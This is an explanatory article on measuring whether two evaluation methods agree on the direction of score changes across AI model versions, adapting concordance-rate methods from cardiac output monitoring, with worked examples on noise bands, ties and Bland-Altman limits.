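# Agreement on the Direction of Change Between Two Evaluation Methods Across Model Versions

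## What does it mean for two evaluation methods to agree on the direction of change?

There is usually more than one way to test whether a new version of an AI model is better or worse than the one before. Two evaluation methods agree on the direction of change when both scores rise from the old version to the new one, or both fall. Over a series of versions, one can count how often this happens, leaving out changes so small that they may be measurement error. The share of the remaining changes on which the two methods agree is their directional agreement, known in medicine as the concordance rate. Anaesthetists developed the technique in the 1990s to check new heart monitors against an established one.

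### Methods, graders and versions

An evaluation method is any procedure that gives a model a score or a rate. Examples include benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), panels of people who rate answers, and monitoring of real use, where a company counts how often a model misbehaves with its customers.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the parts of an automated evaluation. A task is a single problem with a success criterion. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and developers run several trials per task because a model's results can vary between runs. A grader decides whether the output is good enough. The grader may be a program that tests the model's code, a second language model that follows written criteria, or a person. Programs are fast and cheap but tend to reject good answers that take an unexpected form. Language models handle open-ended text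 better, but they cost more than programs and need to be calibrated against human judgement. Human experts can provide that judgement, but they are slow and expensive. Changing the grader creates a new evaluation method, even if the tasks and answers stay the same.

A version is a state of a model that someone scores. It can be a public release or a checkpoint, which is a copy the developer saves during training. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, calls comparing versions the most routine evaluation in language model development. A developer wants to know whether the last round of training helped, and a company whose product runs on someone else's model wants to know whether an upgrade will break anything. According to Anthropic, teams with good evaluations can switch in days, while others face weeks of testing. In both cases the score matters less than the change, which is the new version's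 score minus the old version's score by the same method.

Often one method has more authority than the other. For example, a panel of experts is the reference method, and the language-model grader that might replace it is the test method. With two public benchmarks, there may be no reference method, and then their disagreement does not show which one to believe.

### Level, size and direction

Suppose a woman weighs herself in January and again in March. Her home scale reads 80 kg and then 77 kg. On the same two mornings she also steps on the scale at her gym. Here are four things that the gym scale might read:

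| Gym scale, January → March | Same level as at home? | Same size of change? | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 → 77 kg | yes | yes | yes |
| 82 → 79 kg | no | yes | yes |
| 82 → 81 kg | no | no | yes |
| 78 → 78.5 kg | no | no | no |

Suppose a dieter's home scale reads 80 kg and then 77 kg. A second scale that reads 82 and then 79 is 2 kg too heavy both times, but it still shows her 3 kg loss because the error cancels when she subtracts. A third scale that reads 78 and then 78.5 is slightly closer to the home scale, with differences of 2 kg and 1.5 kg, but it shows her gaining weight.

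Let R₁ and R₂ be the reference method's scores for the old and new versions, and T₁ and T₂ the test method's scores. The methods agree on level if T₁ = R₁ and T₂ = R₂. They agree on the size of the change if T₂ − T₁ = R₂ − R₁, and on its direction if those two differences have the same sign. Perfect agreement on level guarantees agreement on size, which in turn guarantees agreement on direction, but neither guarantee holds in reverse. The methods still agree on direction when the test method shifts every score by a constant or stretches the distances between scores, as long as a higher R always goes with a higher T.

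Real methods never match perfectly, so they can disagree on the direction of change even when their scores are close. Suppose two benchmarks score every version within 2 points of each other. One might be 2 points above the other on the old version and 2 points below it on the new one. Their changes can therefore differ by up to 4 points, and a gain of 3 points on one benchmark can be a loss of 1 point on the other. Changes of this size are common between versions. Cacioli compared two pairs of small open models on 2,000 exam-style questions and found gains of 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Both gains are small enough that another benchmark with scores within 2 points of these could show a loss.

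The kind of agreement needed depends on the purpose. An airline that charges for every kilogram of baggage over a limit needs the level to be right. The dieter can tolerate an error in the level, and if she only wants to know whether the diet is working at all, she can also tolerate an error in the size of the change.

### How a small change gets the wrong sign

Suppose a woman weighs herself twice on a scale whose readings scatter around her true weight with a standard deviation of 0.3 kg. The difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.42 kg, since both contain error. If she has lost 1 kg between weighings, the second reading will be lower about 99% of the time. If she has lost only 0.1 kg, it will be lower about 59% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss.

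A second scale, just as good as the first but with its own errors, would agree with it on direction about 98% of the time for the 1 kg loss and about 52% of the time for the 0.1 kg loss. Both scales work properly and measure the same thing. But if many of the changes counted were as small as 0.1 kg, the overall agreement rate would be near one half, and a careless reader would conclude that the two scales' readings were unrelated.

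Gelman and Carlin, in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), call an estimate that points in the wrong direction a Type S error, where S stands for sign. *How large should the next study be?*, a paper on repeating medical trials, gives a simple formula for the chance of avoiding one. Suppose z is the observed change divided by its standard error (the typical size of its random error). If every size of true change was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the observed sign is right is Φ(|z|), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 69% for a change half as large as its standard error, 84% for a change equal to it, and 98% for a change twice as large. These probabilities are somewhat too high if most true changes are close to zero, as they may well be between neighbouring checkpoints.

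The same paper quotes the statistician John Tukey, who thought it foolish to ask whether two treatments differ, because they always do in some decimal place. He thought we should first ask whether we can tell the direction of the difference. Sometimes we can't, and then it is better to set the case aside than to record a sign determined by chance.

The noise band is the range of changes that an analyst treats as too small to trust and leaves out of the count. In medicine, it is called the exclusion zone. Odor, Bampoe and Cecconi (2017), in *Cardiac Output Monitoring*, describe a closely related threshold, the least significant change, below which a doctor should not treat a movement on the monitor as real. Cacioli borrowed a similar rule from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to decide whether a patient has improved by more than the questionnaire's imprecision. Cacioli applied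 it to single benchmark questions, asking each model every question ten times. When the two Llama versions answered each question only once, the answers to 329 questions appeared to change from right to wrong or the reverse. For 83 of those questions, the repeated answers showed no change beyond the noise.

A wider noise band leaves fewer changes to count, and the result then describes only large changes. A tie, where a method shows no change between two versions, is a separate problem because it has no sign to compare.

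### Heart monitors

Cardiac output is the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute. The usual reference method for measuring it in surgery is thermodilution, in which a doctor injects cool fluid through a catheter that runs into the pulmonary artery, and a computer calculates the flow from how the temperature recovers. Manufacturers have developed many less invasive devices, and researchers have had to test whether their readings are reliable.

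For a long time they did this mainly by comparing levels, using a plot introduced by the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman that shows the difference between the two devices for each pair of simultaneous readings. As Hiraishi, Tanioka and Shimokawa (2021) explain in *Concordance rate of a four-quadrant plot for repeated measurements*, the plot ignores the order of the readings. Shuffling the pairs from a patient's morning and evening would leave it unchanged, so it cannot show whether the device followed the patient's decline in the afternoon. Yet this may be what the anaesthetist most needs to know. *Evaluation of cardiac output by 5 arterial pulse contour techniques* argues that at the bedside, tracking the direction of changes can be more useful than one highly accurate reading in a stable patient.

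Perrino, O'Connor and Luther (1994), in *Transtracheal Doppler Cardiac-Output Monitoring*, compared an ultrasound device with thermodilution, using 250 pairs of readings from 30 patients in surgery. Besides comparing levels, they tested how well the device detected changes of more than 15% in the thermodilution reading. It detected 92% of these and gave a false alarm for 13% of the others. Hiraishi and colleagues credit this paper with the first use of the four-quadrant plot, in which each point is one change, with the reference method's change on the horizontal axis and the test method's on the vertical axis. The methods agree on direction for points in the upper right (both up) and lower left (both down), and disagree for points in the other two quadrants.

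Four years later, Perrino, Harris and Luther (1998) published a study of another ultrasound technique, *Intraoperative Determination of Cardiac Output*, that shows all three kinds of agreement. They had 110 pairs of readings from 32 patients. On level, the two methods differed by an average of only 0.01 litres per minute, with a standard deviation of 0.56, against a mean output of 4.6. On direction, the ultrasound reading changed the same way as thermodilution in 37 of the 38 cases where thermodilution had changed by more than 1 litre per minute. Agreement on size was weaker, as the ultrasound changes averaged 86% of the thermodilution changes. With 110 readings from 32 patients, there can be at most 78 changes from one reading to the next, so the 1-litre threshold may have excluded about half of them.

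A method can match the reference's average level without matching its direction of change, although the two went together in that study. *Disagreement in cardiac output measurements between fourth-generation FloTrac and critical care ultrasonography* reports that a monitor used on patients in circulatory shock gave readings that were on average within 0.2 litres per minute of the ultrasound reference, but matched the direction of only 64.4% of the 45 changes larger than half a litre per minute. The average difference was small because widely scattered errors in both directions cancelled out. The reverse is also possible. *Accuracy and precision of non-invasive cardiac output monitoring by electrical cardiometry*, a review of a device that uses electrodes on the skin, found it unfit for measuring absolute values but left open the possibility that it could be used to follow trends.

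Researchers had rarely looked into this when Critchley, Lee and Ho published *A Critical Review of the Ability of Continuous Cardiac Output Monitors* (2010). They found 202 articles from 1997 to 2009 that compared methods of continuous measurement. Of these, 41 addressed trends and only 23 analysed them in any depth. There was no standard method. Some researchers plotted both devices' readings against time and judged by eye, some ran regressions, and some made Bland-Altman plots of the changes. Critchley and colleagues concluded that the consensus was to use the four-quadrant plot with small changes excluded, and they gave a benchmark for a good concordance rate. Saugel, Grothe and Wagner observed in *Tracking Changes in Cardiac Output* (2015) that the plot was by then widely used in this field. Practice has remained uneven. In the review of electrical cardiometry, 7 of 13 studies in adults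 tested trends, using several different statistics, and none of the studies in children did.

### What depends on the answer for AI

A developer who wants only to pick the better of two versions can replace human experts with a cheaper grader that scores 5 points too high, provided it is equally generous to both. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) offers some support for this in mathematics, where five graders with slightly different starting levels all showed similar gains. But a rule such as "release only above 90%" depends on the level, so the 5-point error would matter.

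The generosity also has to stay constant over time. Language-model graders get updated too, and if last year's grader scored the old version and this year's scored the new one, a shift in the grader looks just like a change in the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) separates a shift in the grader's average score from a change in how it ranks answers. Evaluators can correct for a shift in the average, but if the new grader reverses the order of two answers, no adjustment of the old scores will reproduce the new order.

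Two benchmarks can disagree on the direction of change and both be right, because a model can improve in one subject and get worse in another. Llama 3.1 did better overall than Llama 3 on Cacioli's questions, which covered physics, law, psychology and economics. In physics, however, its answers got reliably better on only about 66 questions for every 100 on which they got reliably worse. With Qwen 3, the losses were in law. A physicist and an economist who each tested Llama 3.1 on their own subject could well have reached opposite conclusions about the update without either making a measurement error.

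Agreement on direction matters most for safety tests before a release, because the reference method, real use, only becomes available afterwards. If the test shows a harmful behaviour becoming rarer and it then becomes more common among millions of users, the developer has released the model on a false assurance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the direction of such changes the simplest question for a release decision. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that getting the rate right takes more than getting the direction right. A test that predicts a rise from 1 case in 100,000 conversations to 2 has the direction right even if the true figure is 40, but a developer who would have accepted 2 might well have held the model back at 40.

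## What do Bland-Altman limits and Lin's concordance measure, and what do they miss?

Bland and Altman's limits of agreement and Lin's concordance coefficient, the two best-known tools for comparing the levels of two methods, describe how close the methods' scores are for the same version. Statisticians were comparing levels before anaesthetists began counting directions, and their tools are still widely used, for heart monitors and for language-model graders. Either measure can look excellent when the methods disagree about the direction of most changes. Lin's coefficient can also look poor when the methods agree about the direction of every change.

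### Why correlation is not agreement

In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) criticized the common practice of measuring the same people with two instruments, finding a high correlation coefficient, r, and concluding that the instruments agreed. r equals 1 when the points lie on any rising straight line, but the instruments agree only when the points lie on the line where both readings are equal. For example, skinfold calipers measure a double layer of fat. If one doctor records the full reading and another records half of it, their figures are perfectly correlated even though every pair differs by a factor of two.

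Correlation also depends on how much the subjects differ from each other. Bland and Altman measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large flow meter and a small one, and found a correlation of 0.94. Among the people below 500 litres per minute it was 0.88, and among those above it was 0.90. The correlation is higher for the whole group because its range is wider, not because the meters agree better. Similarly, if a 2022 model scores far below a 2026 model on two AI benchmarks, the benchmarks will correlate strongly for that reason alone, even if a recent update raised the score on one and lowered it on the other.

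A high correlation between two methods also reveals little about whether they agree on the direction of change. The two flow meters had a correlation of 0.94. Each person blew twice into each meter, and from the first blow to the second, the meters' readings moved the same way for 7 people and opposite ways for 9, with one tie. There is no reason to think that anyone's lungs changed between blows, so these changes were only measurement error.

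### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman's alternative is to subtract one method's reading from the other's for each subject and study the differences. Let d be the mean of these differences and s their standard deviation. The limits of agreement are

d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s.

If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall between the limits. For the flow meters, d was only −2.1 litres per minute, but s was 38.8. Rounding 1.96 up to 2, Bland and Altman got limits of −79.7 and 75.5, in people whose readings ranged from about 180 to 660. They judged these limits unacceptable for clinical use, but they accepted a new oxygen monitor whose limits against an established one were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points. The acceptable width depends on what the reading is for, and they advised researchers to decide it before collecting the data.

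The user can correct the mean difference d by subtracting it from every reading, but this does not correct the scatter s.

Bland and Altman also recommended plotting each difference against the mean of the two readings, to see whether the error grows with the quantity measured. If it grows in proportion, they take logarithms of the readings first, and the limits become ratios when converted back. In one of their examples, the limits for a heart measurement made along one axis were 0.80 and 1.27 times the same measurement made along another. Ratios would also suit rates of harmful behaviour in AI models, where an error of 1 case in 10,000 is trivial for a common behaviour but very large relative to the rate of a rare one.

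The limits are estimates, each with a standard error of roughly √(3s²/n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of subjects. With 17 people, the upper limit for the flow meters could plausibly have been anywhere from 41 to 110. With six model versions, the standard error of each limit would be about 0.7s, which is large when the limits are only about 2s from the mean difference.

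### Lin's coefficient

Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, proposed a single number based on the line of equality, the 45-degree line through the origin. The reasoning starts from the average squared difference between the two methods' scores, X and Y. Write μ for a mean, σ² for a variance and σ_XY for the covariance, which is positive when high X goes with high Y. Then

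average of (X − Y)² = (μ_X − μ_Y)² + σ_X² + σ_Y² − 2σ_XY.

This is zero only if every pair of scores is equal. To turn it into a coefficient, divide it by the value it would have if the two methods were uncorrelated, which is the same expression without the last term, and subtract the result from 1. What remains is

Lin's concordance = 2σ_XY / [σ_X² + σ_Y² + (μ_X − μ_Y)²].

Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* gives the same formula with sample estimates in place of the true means and variances. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. NCSS's *Lins Concordance Correlation Coefficient* adds that it is never further from zero than the ordinary correlation. The two are equal when the methods have the same mean and spread, and a difference in either moves the concordance coefficient closer to zero.

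Lin's coefficient fixes the problem with the calipers, but it still depends on the range of scores because the variances appear in its formula. If one method always scores 12 points below the other, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to σ² / (σ² + 72), where σ is the standard deviation of the versions' scores. Lin's concordance is then 0.26 when the standard deviation is 5 points and 0.85 when it is 20, although the methods differ by 12 points in both cases. Adding a few very old models to a comparison is enough to raise the coefficient, because they widen the spread of scores, even though neither method has improved.

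### Two methods compared on six versions

Suppose Method A is the reference, and a developer has scored six successive versions of a model with it and with two other methods:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 40 | 41 | 60 | 59 | 80 | 81 |
| Method B | 28 | 29 | 48 | 47 | 68 | 69 |
| Method C | 41 | 40 | 59 | 60 | 81 | 80 |

Method B's scores are always 12 points below A's. Method C's scores are always within 1 point of A's, but they reverse the order within each pair of neighbouring scores.

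| Compared with Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Lin's concordance | 0.79 | 0.998 |
| Limits of agreement | −12 to −12 | −2.1 to 2.1 |
| Successive changes in the same direction | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

(The variances in Lin's formula here divide by six. Dividing by five would raise B's value to 0.82.)

The statistics program MedCalc offers a scale, proposed by McBride in 2005, on which a Lin's concordance below 0.90 is "poor" and one above 0.99 is "almost perfect". On this scale, Method B is poor and Method C is almost perfect. Yet a developer who used Method B would have drawn the right conclusion about every update, while one who used Method C would have been wrong about three out of five.

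The reason is again the wide range of scores. The scores fall into three clusters, near 40, 60 and 80, and both methods put the clusters in the same order. The differences between clusters account for nearly all the variance. Between each cluster's two versions, Lin's concordance between A and C is −1, the lowest possible value. Two versions are far too few to calculate a coefficient from in practice, but many decisions about updates are choices between two neighbouring versions.

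The three updates on which A and C disagree are all 1-point changes, which may be just noise. A noise band of 2 points removes all three and leaves the two large gains, on which the methods agree. It also reduces the number of changes counted for B from five to two. The right width depends on how much each method's scores vary when nothing has changed.

### Limits of agreement for changes

Directional agreement discards the size of each change. To keep the size, an analyst can apply Bland and Altman's method to the changes instead of the scores. The analyst subtracts the reference method's change from the test method's change for each update, then calculates the mean and standard deviation of these differences across updates, as before.

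For Method B, every result is zero, so the limits are zero too. For Method C, the results are −2, 0, 2, 0 and −2, which gives limits of about −3.7 and 2.9. This means that if A shows a gain of more than 3.7 points, C will nearly always show a gain too, and if A shows a loss of more than 2.9 points, C will nearly always show a loss. When A shows a smaller change, C could show a change in either direction. Five changes are too few to give reliable limits, especially since consecutive changes share a version, and an error in that version's score affects both.

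It is also possible to work out when the limits for changes will be narrower than the limits for levels. Let e₁ and e₂ be the test method's error, relative to the reference, on the old and new versions. The two methods' changes differ by e₂ − e₁. If the errors have standard deviation s and a correlation of r with each other, this difference has a standard deviation of

s√(2(1 − r)).

When the errors are unrelated, the limits for changes are about 1.4 times as wide as those for levels. When r is above 0.5, they are narrower than those for levels, because most of the error carries over from one version to the next and cancels. For example, a grader that marks down short answers will lower the scores of two versions by about the same amount if both write short answers. If the new version writes longer answers, the error no longer cancels, and the grader's scores show a gain that may not exist.

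### Several readings from one subject

The calculation of s assumes that each pair of readings is independent, as it would be if each pair came from a different person. Heart monitor studies usually take many readings from each patient. *Agreement between methods of measurement with multiple observations per individual* (Bland and Altman, 2007) cites one with 2,390 observations from 7 patients. If a device reads 1 litre too high in one patient because of the shape of their arteries, it will probably do so all day, so 300 readings from that patient are little more useful than one for judging how the device performs in other people. Treating the readings as independent can make the limits too narrow, so the methods seem to agree better than they do.

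The remedy depends on whether the true value changes between readings. If it does, each reading by one method must stay paired with the simultaneous reading by the other. The analyst takes the difference within each pair and splits the variance of these differences into the variation within each patient and the variation between patients' average differences. The limits are calculated from the sum of the two. Bland and Altman applied this to 60 pairs of readings from 12 surgical patients and got a standard deviation of 0.99, compared with 0.96 when they ignored which patient each pair came from. The gap was small because each patient had only three to seven pairs, and it grows as the number of pairs per patient rises.

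If the true value is constant, pairing carries no information. The analyst can average each method's repeated readings, but averages scatter less than single readings do, so the variance lost by averaging has to be added back. With two readings by each method, the corrected standard deviation is

√(s_D² + s₁²/4 + s₂²/4),

where s_D is the standard deviation of the differences between the averages, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the differences between each method's own two readings. For the flow meters, this raised the figure from 33.2 to 37.7.

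Both situations arise with AI models. Five runs of a benchmark on one finished version are repeated readings of a constant, since the model stays the same between runs. Twenty checkpoints from one training run are more like twenty readings from one patient whose condition is changing, and they are weak evidence about how the two methods would compare on another company's model. Bland and Altman's method also assumes that the differences within a patient are independent, but in the surgical data neighbouring differences appeared to be related in some patients, and Bland and Altman left this problem unsolved. Neighbouring checkpoints probably have the same problem.

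Repeated readings also show how consistent each method is, which limits how well it can agree with any other method. Two readings of the same person could be expected to differ by up to 56 litres per minute with the small flow meter and by up to 43 with the large one, so even a perfect new meter would have disagreed with either of them.

### A heart monitor with poor levels and good direction

Khwannimit and Jomsuriya (2020), in *Comparison the accuracy and trending ability of cardiac index*, found something like Method B in an intensive care unit in Thailand. They tested the fourth-generation FloTrac, a monitor that estimates blood flow from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery, on 31 patients with septic shock. The reference was a form of thermodilution, repeated every eight hours for two days. Both methods gave the cardiac index, which is cardiac output divided by the patient's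 body surface area.

Over 156 pairs of readings, the mean difference was only 0.14 litres per minute per square metre, but the limits of agreement were −1.62 and 1.91. Researchers in this field often divide 1.96s by the average reference reading to get a percentage error. Here it was 47.4%, above the 45% maximum that Khwannimit and Jomsuriya had set. Directional agreement, excluding changes below 10%, was 93.6%, above their minimum of 90%. They concluded that the monitor was not accurate enough to measure the cardiac index but could track changes in it.

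Part of the explanation may be that the monitor's error varied with the resistance of the patient's blood vessels. If a patient's resistance stays roughly the same between two readings, much of the error cancels in the change. But the result depends on more than the device, because the same generation of FloTrac did much worse on direction in the comparison with ultrasound.

Khwannimit and Jomsuriya also recorded a second reference every two hours, a continuous estimate from the thermodilution equipment. Both verdicts were reversed against this reference. The percentage error was 44.8%, just within their limit, and directional agreement was 85.4%, below their minimum. All four results are fairly close to the thresholds, so any single verdict is weak evidence. But a shorter gap between readings probably means smaller real changes, which are harder to get right even when the levels are no further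 apart.

The study also has limits of agreement for changes. On 56 occasions the doctors raised a patient's dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and compared how much the index had changed by FloTrac and by the second reference. The limits were −1.73 and 0.8, and directional agreement was 95.8%. The average rise was only about 0.5 by the reference and 0.7 by FloTrac, so the error in the size of a change was often larger than the change itself. The high directional agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both readings tended to rise after the drug and would often have matched anyway. (The reported mean difference between the changes, −0.47, is also hard to reconcile with those two averages, which imply a gap of about 0.2.)

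### How studies of graders report agreement

Researchers who test language-model graders against people mostly compare levels, one answer at a time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used such graders on medical tasks. They summarised the results with three measures:

| Measure | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with the same verdict | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
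| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

Cohen's kappa is the share of identical verdicts, corrected for chance matches. If P is the observed share and C the share expected by chance, kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C). The correction can be large. In one study, the grader and the experts gave the same verdict on 80% of answers, but kappa was only 0.59, which implies that they would have matched on about 51% of answers by chance.

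*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as graders, first with correlation and then with kappa. The models graded 1,994 answers that three human experts had also graded. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human average, and 27 of those also passed a second test based on kappa. The second test is meant to catch graders that are consistently too harsh or too lenient, which correlation misses. A grader that behaved like Method B could fail the second test and still be right about the direction of every update.

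Others use the intraclass correlation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, chose a form that measures absolute agreement, because ordinary correlation ignores shifts in how generously a grader scores. They compared six language models with twelve people on 150 items and found that agreement was highest on a scale of 0 to 5 and lowest on a scale of 0 to 10. For two columns of scores, one human and one from a model, their formula is the same as Lin's concordance except for a small term that vanishes as the number of items grows, so it depends on range in the same way. They warn that a coefficient pooled over several benchmarks can hide poor agreement on some of them, as the wide spread between clusters hid Method C's reversals.

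A few studies come closer to a Bland-Altman analysis by reporting the mean difference. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models grade 300 answers from 0 to 100 and compared their scores with the average of nine people's scores. LLaMA-3-8B scored the answers 23 points too high on average, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human scores, although it gave 97.3% of the answers the same score three times in a row. All 300 answers came from a single model, so we can't tell whether the 23-point difference would stay constant from one version to the next.

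A developer compares the average scores of two versions, and Bland-Altman limits and Lin's concordance computed on single answers are a poor guide to whether two methods agree on that difference. If a grader's errors on single answers have a standard deviation of 20 points but are unrelated to which version wrote the answer, they nearly average out over 1,000 answers from each version, and the measured change will typically be off by only about 0.9 points. Another grader may be much more accurate on each answer but add 3 points to long ones. If the new version is 1 point worse and always writes long answers where the old one never did, this grader will report a gain of 2 points. Li, Li and colleagues list a preference for longer answers among the biases of language-model graders.

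Agreement can also fall when the material changes. In one study from the same review, a grader had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators on a set of medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. A new model version also changes the material, because it produces answers on which nobody has checked the grader.

Li, Li and colleagues sort the measures used in these studies into nine categories, none of which compares changes in a grader's scores between model versions with changes in a human panel's scores. The closest is the win rate, the share of questions on which a grader prefers one model's answer to another's. If the models are an old and a new version, and people judge the same pairs of answers, comparing the grader's win rate with the people's shows whether they agree on the direction of that one update.

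## How is directional agreement computed, and which changes are left out?

Directional agreement is easy to calculate once the analyst has decided which changes to count, but different reasonable choices can give quite different figures for the same scores.

### The calculation

Suppose a developer has scored nine successive versions of a model with a panel of experts (the reference method) and with a language-model grader (the test method). Subtracting each score from the next gives eight changes per method, in points:

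| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | +6 | +1 | −3 | +8 | −0.5 | +4 | +0.5 | −5 |
| Grader | +4 | +0.5 | −5 | −0.5 | +1 | +7 | +5 | +3 |

On a four-quadrant plot of these changes, five updates (1, 2, 3, 6 and 7) lie in the two quadrants where the methods agree, and the other three lie outside them. The developer then removes updates 2 and 5, which fall inside the 2-point noise band because neither method's score changed by more than 2 points. The methods agree on four of the remaining six updates, so directional agreement is 4/6, or 67%.

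Hiraishi and colleagues give the formula. Let N be the number of changes and S the number with the same sign, and let N_b and S_b be the corresponding numbers inside the band. Then

directional agreement = (S − S_b) / (N − N_b),

which here is (5 − 1) / (8 − 2). In a medical study, N is the number of patients times the number of changes per patient, since researchers subtract only readings from the same patient. An analyst who pools several companies' models should likewise subtract only within each company's series.

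Rieger, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts* that a missing score removes two changes, the one leading up to it and the one after it. This matters when a developer has only eight changes.

The analyst also has to choose how far apart the readings should be. Rieger and colleagues used intensive care records to compare non-invasive blood pressure readings with readings taken inside an artery. For systolic pressure, the two moved in the same direction 55% of the time over one minute and 69% over 15 minutes, probably because the real changes were larger over the longer interval. Comparing each model version with the one two releases earlier could raise agreement in the same way, but the result would no longer show whether the methods agree about single updates.

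### The shape of the band

The 2-point band in the example is a square on the plot because it removes an update only if both changes are small. Medical researchers usually use this shape. *Nexfin Noninvasive Continuous Hemodynamic Monitoring*, for instance, excludes a pair of readings only if both monitors showed a change of no more than 1 litre per minute, or of less than 15%.

Rieger and colleagues describe two other shapes. A strip removes every update on which one chosen method shows a small change, whatever the other method shows. A cross removes every update on which either method shows a small change. Three of the eight updates are enough to tell the shapes apart:

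| Band (2 points) | Update 5: both small (−0.5, +1) | Update 4: large rise, tiny fall (+8, −0.5) | Update 7: tiny rise, large rise (+0.5, +5) | Directional agreement, all updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | disagreement | disagreement | agreement | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Square | out | disagreement | agreement | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Strip on the panel | out | disagreement | out | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Strip on the grader | out | out | agreement | 4 of 5 (80%) |
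| Cross | out | out | out | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The results with a band run from 60% to 80%, although the scores and the width of the band are the same throughout.

For update 4, the panel measured a gain of 8 points and the grader measured a loss of half a point. A second run of the grader might well have given a gain of half a point, which is a reason to leave the update out, as a cross-shaped band does. But leaving it out also hides the grader's failure to detect a large improvement. With a cross-shaped band, a grader that detected only one real change in ten, but got the direction of that one right, would have a directional agreement of 100%.

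A square keeps the missed changes in the count, but they agree only by chance. If the grader's tiny changes are pure noise, about half will have the same sign as the panel's large ones and count as agreement. The insensitive grader would then score about 55% on the panel's large changes, which is at least low enough to raise suspicion. When Rieger and colleagues evaluated estimates of COVID-19 hospital admissions in Germany, they chose a rectangular band so that a large change in the true figure would stay in the count even if an estimate had missed it.

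A strip suits an analyst with a narrower question. A strip on the reference method limits the count to changes that the reference shows clearly, and so tests whether the other method moves in the same direction. Perrino and colleagues did this in 1998 when they counted only cases where thermodilution had changed by more than 1 litre per minute. But such a strip leaves out false alarms like update 7, where the grader rose by 5 points and the panel barely moved. A strip on the test method limits the count to changes that the grader shows clearly. This is closer to what developers need if they plan to dismiss the panel and rely on the grader, because they will then have to decide whether to believe the grader's changes without the panel to check them against.

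### Ties, and a table with nine cells

A tie has no sign, so the analyst needs a rule for it. Ties are common when a score is a small count. If a safety test finds no harmful answers from either the old or the new version, the measured change is zero, even if such answers have become more common in real use.

Hiraishi and colleagues' formula counts a change of zero as a rise, so a tie on one method agrees with a large rise on the other and disagrees with a large fall. Agreement can therefore depend on whether the developer reports accuracy or error rates. For example, if one benchmark shows no change and another shows accuracy rising by 5 points, the methods agree, but they disagree if the developer reports the same results as error rates, because the second benchmark then shows a fall of 5 points.

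Rieger and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the two changes together and counting agreement only when the product is above zero. A tie makes the product zero, so it counts as disagreement unless the band removes it. In their blood pressure results over one minute, the non-invasive systolic reading had the right direction in 59% of the cases where it rose and 58% of the cases where it fell, but in only 55% of cases overall. The overall figure must be lower because it includes cases where the non-invasive reading did not change, which count as failures. Judging by the three percentages, these were about 6% of the total.

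Analysts could also drop all ties or count each as half an agreement. Dropping them, like using a cross-shaped band, has the drawback of not penalizing a method that often shows no change.

A table can keep these cases visible. The developer sorts each method's changes into up, flat and down, where flat means a change of 2 points or less, and counts the combinations:

| | Grader up | Grader flat | Grader down |
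|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel up** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Panel flat** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Panel down** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In this table, a square band removes the middle cell, a strip on the panel removes the middle row, a strip on the grader removes the middle column, and a cross removes both the row and the column. Reporting the whole table avoids having to choose a band shape. Of the five updates on which the panel's score clearly moved, the grader's score moved the same way on three, stayed flat on one and moved the opposite way on one. Of the three on which the panel's score was flat, the grader's score moved on one. Some of these errors may matter much more to a developer than others. If the scores measure safety, a grader score that stays flat when the panel's score falls is nearly as bad as one that rises.

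The table's nine cells need more data than a single percentage does. Eight updates spread over nine cells give little information about any one cell.

It can also be useful to compute agreement separately for rises and falls. Rieger and colleagues did this for the German hospital estimates, which various research groups produced before the final figures were available. One model, labelled RKI, had the right direction over seven days 72% of the time. It was right 98% of the time when it showed a fall, but only 60% of the time when it showed a rise. An official could have relied on it when deciding whether to loosen restrictions, but not when deciding whether to tighten them. All ten models were more reliable about falls than about rises. For a company whose models nearly always improve, the rare falls are the interesting cases, and the overall percentage could be high even if the test method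 missed most of them.

### The 92% benchmark

Critchley and colleagues proposed that directional agreement above 92%, with a 15% band, indicates that a heart monitor tracks changes well. They based the benchmark on their review of the literature, so it reflects what researchers in the field considered good performance rather than how many wrong directions a patient can safely tolerate. The band has a somewhat firmer basis in receiver operating characteristic curves, which show how many real changes each possible cut-off would catch and how many false ones it would let through.

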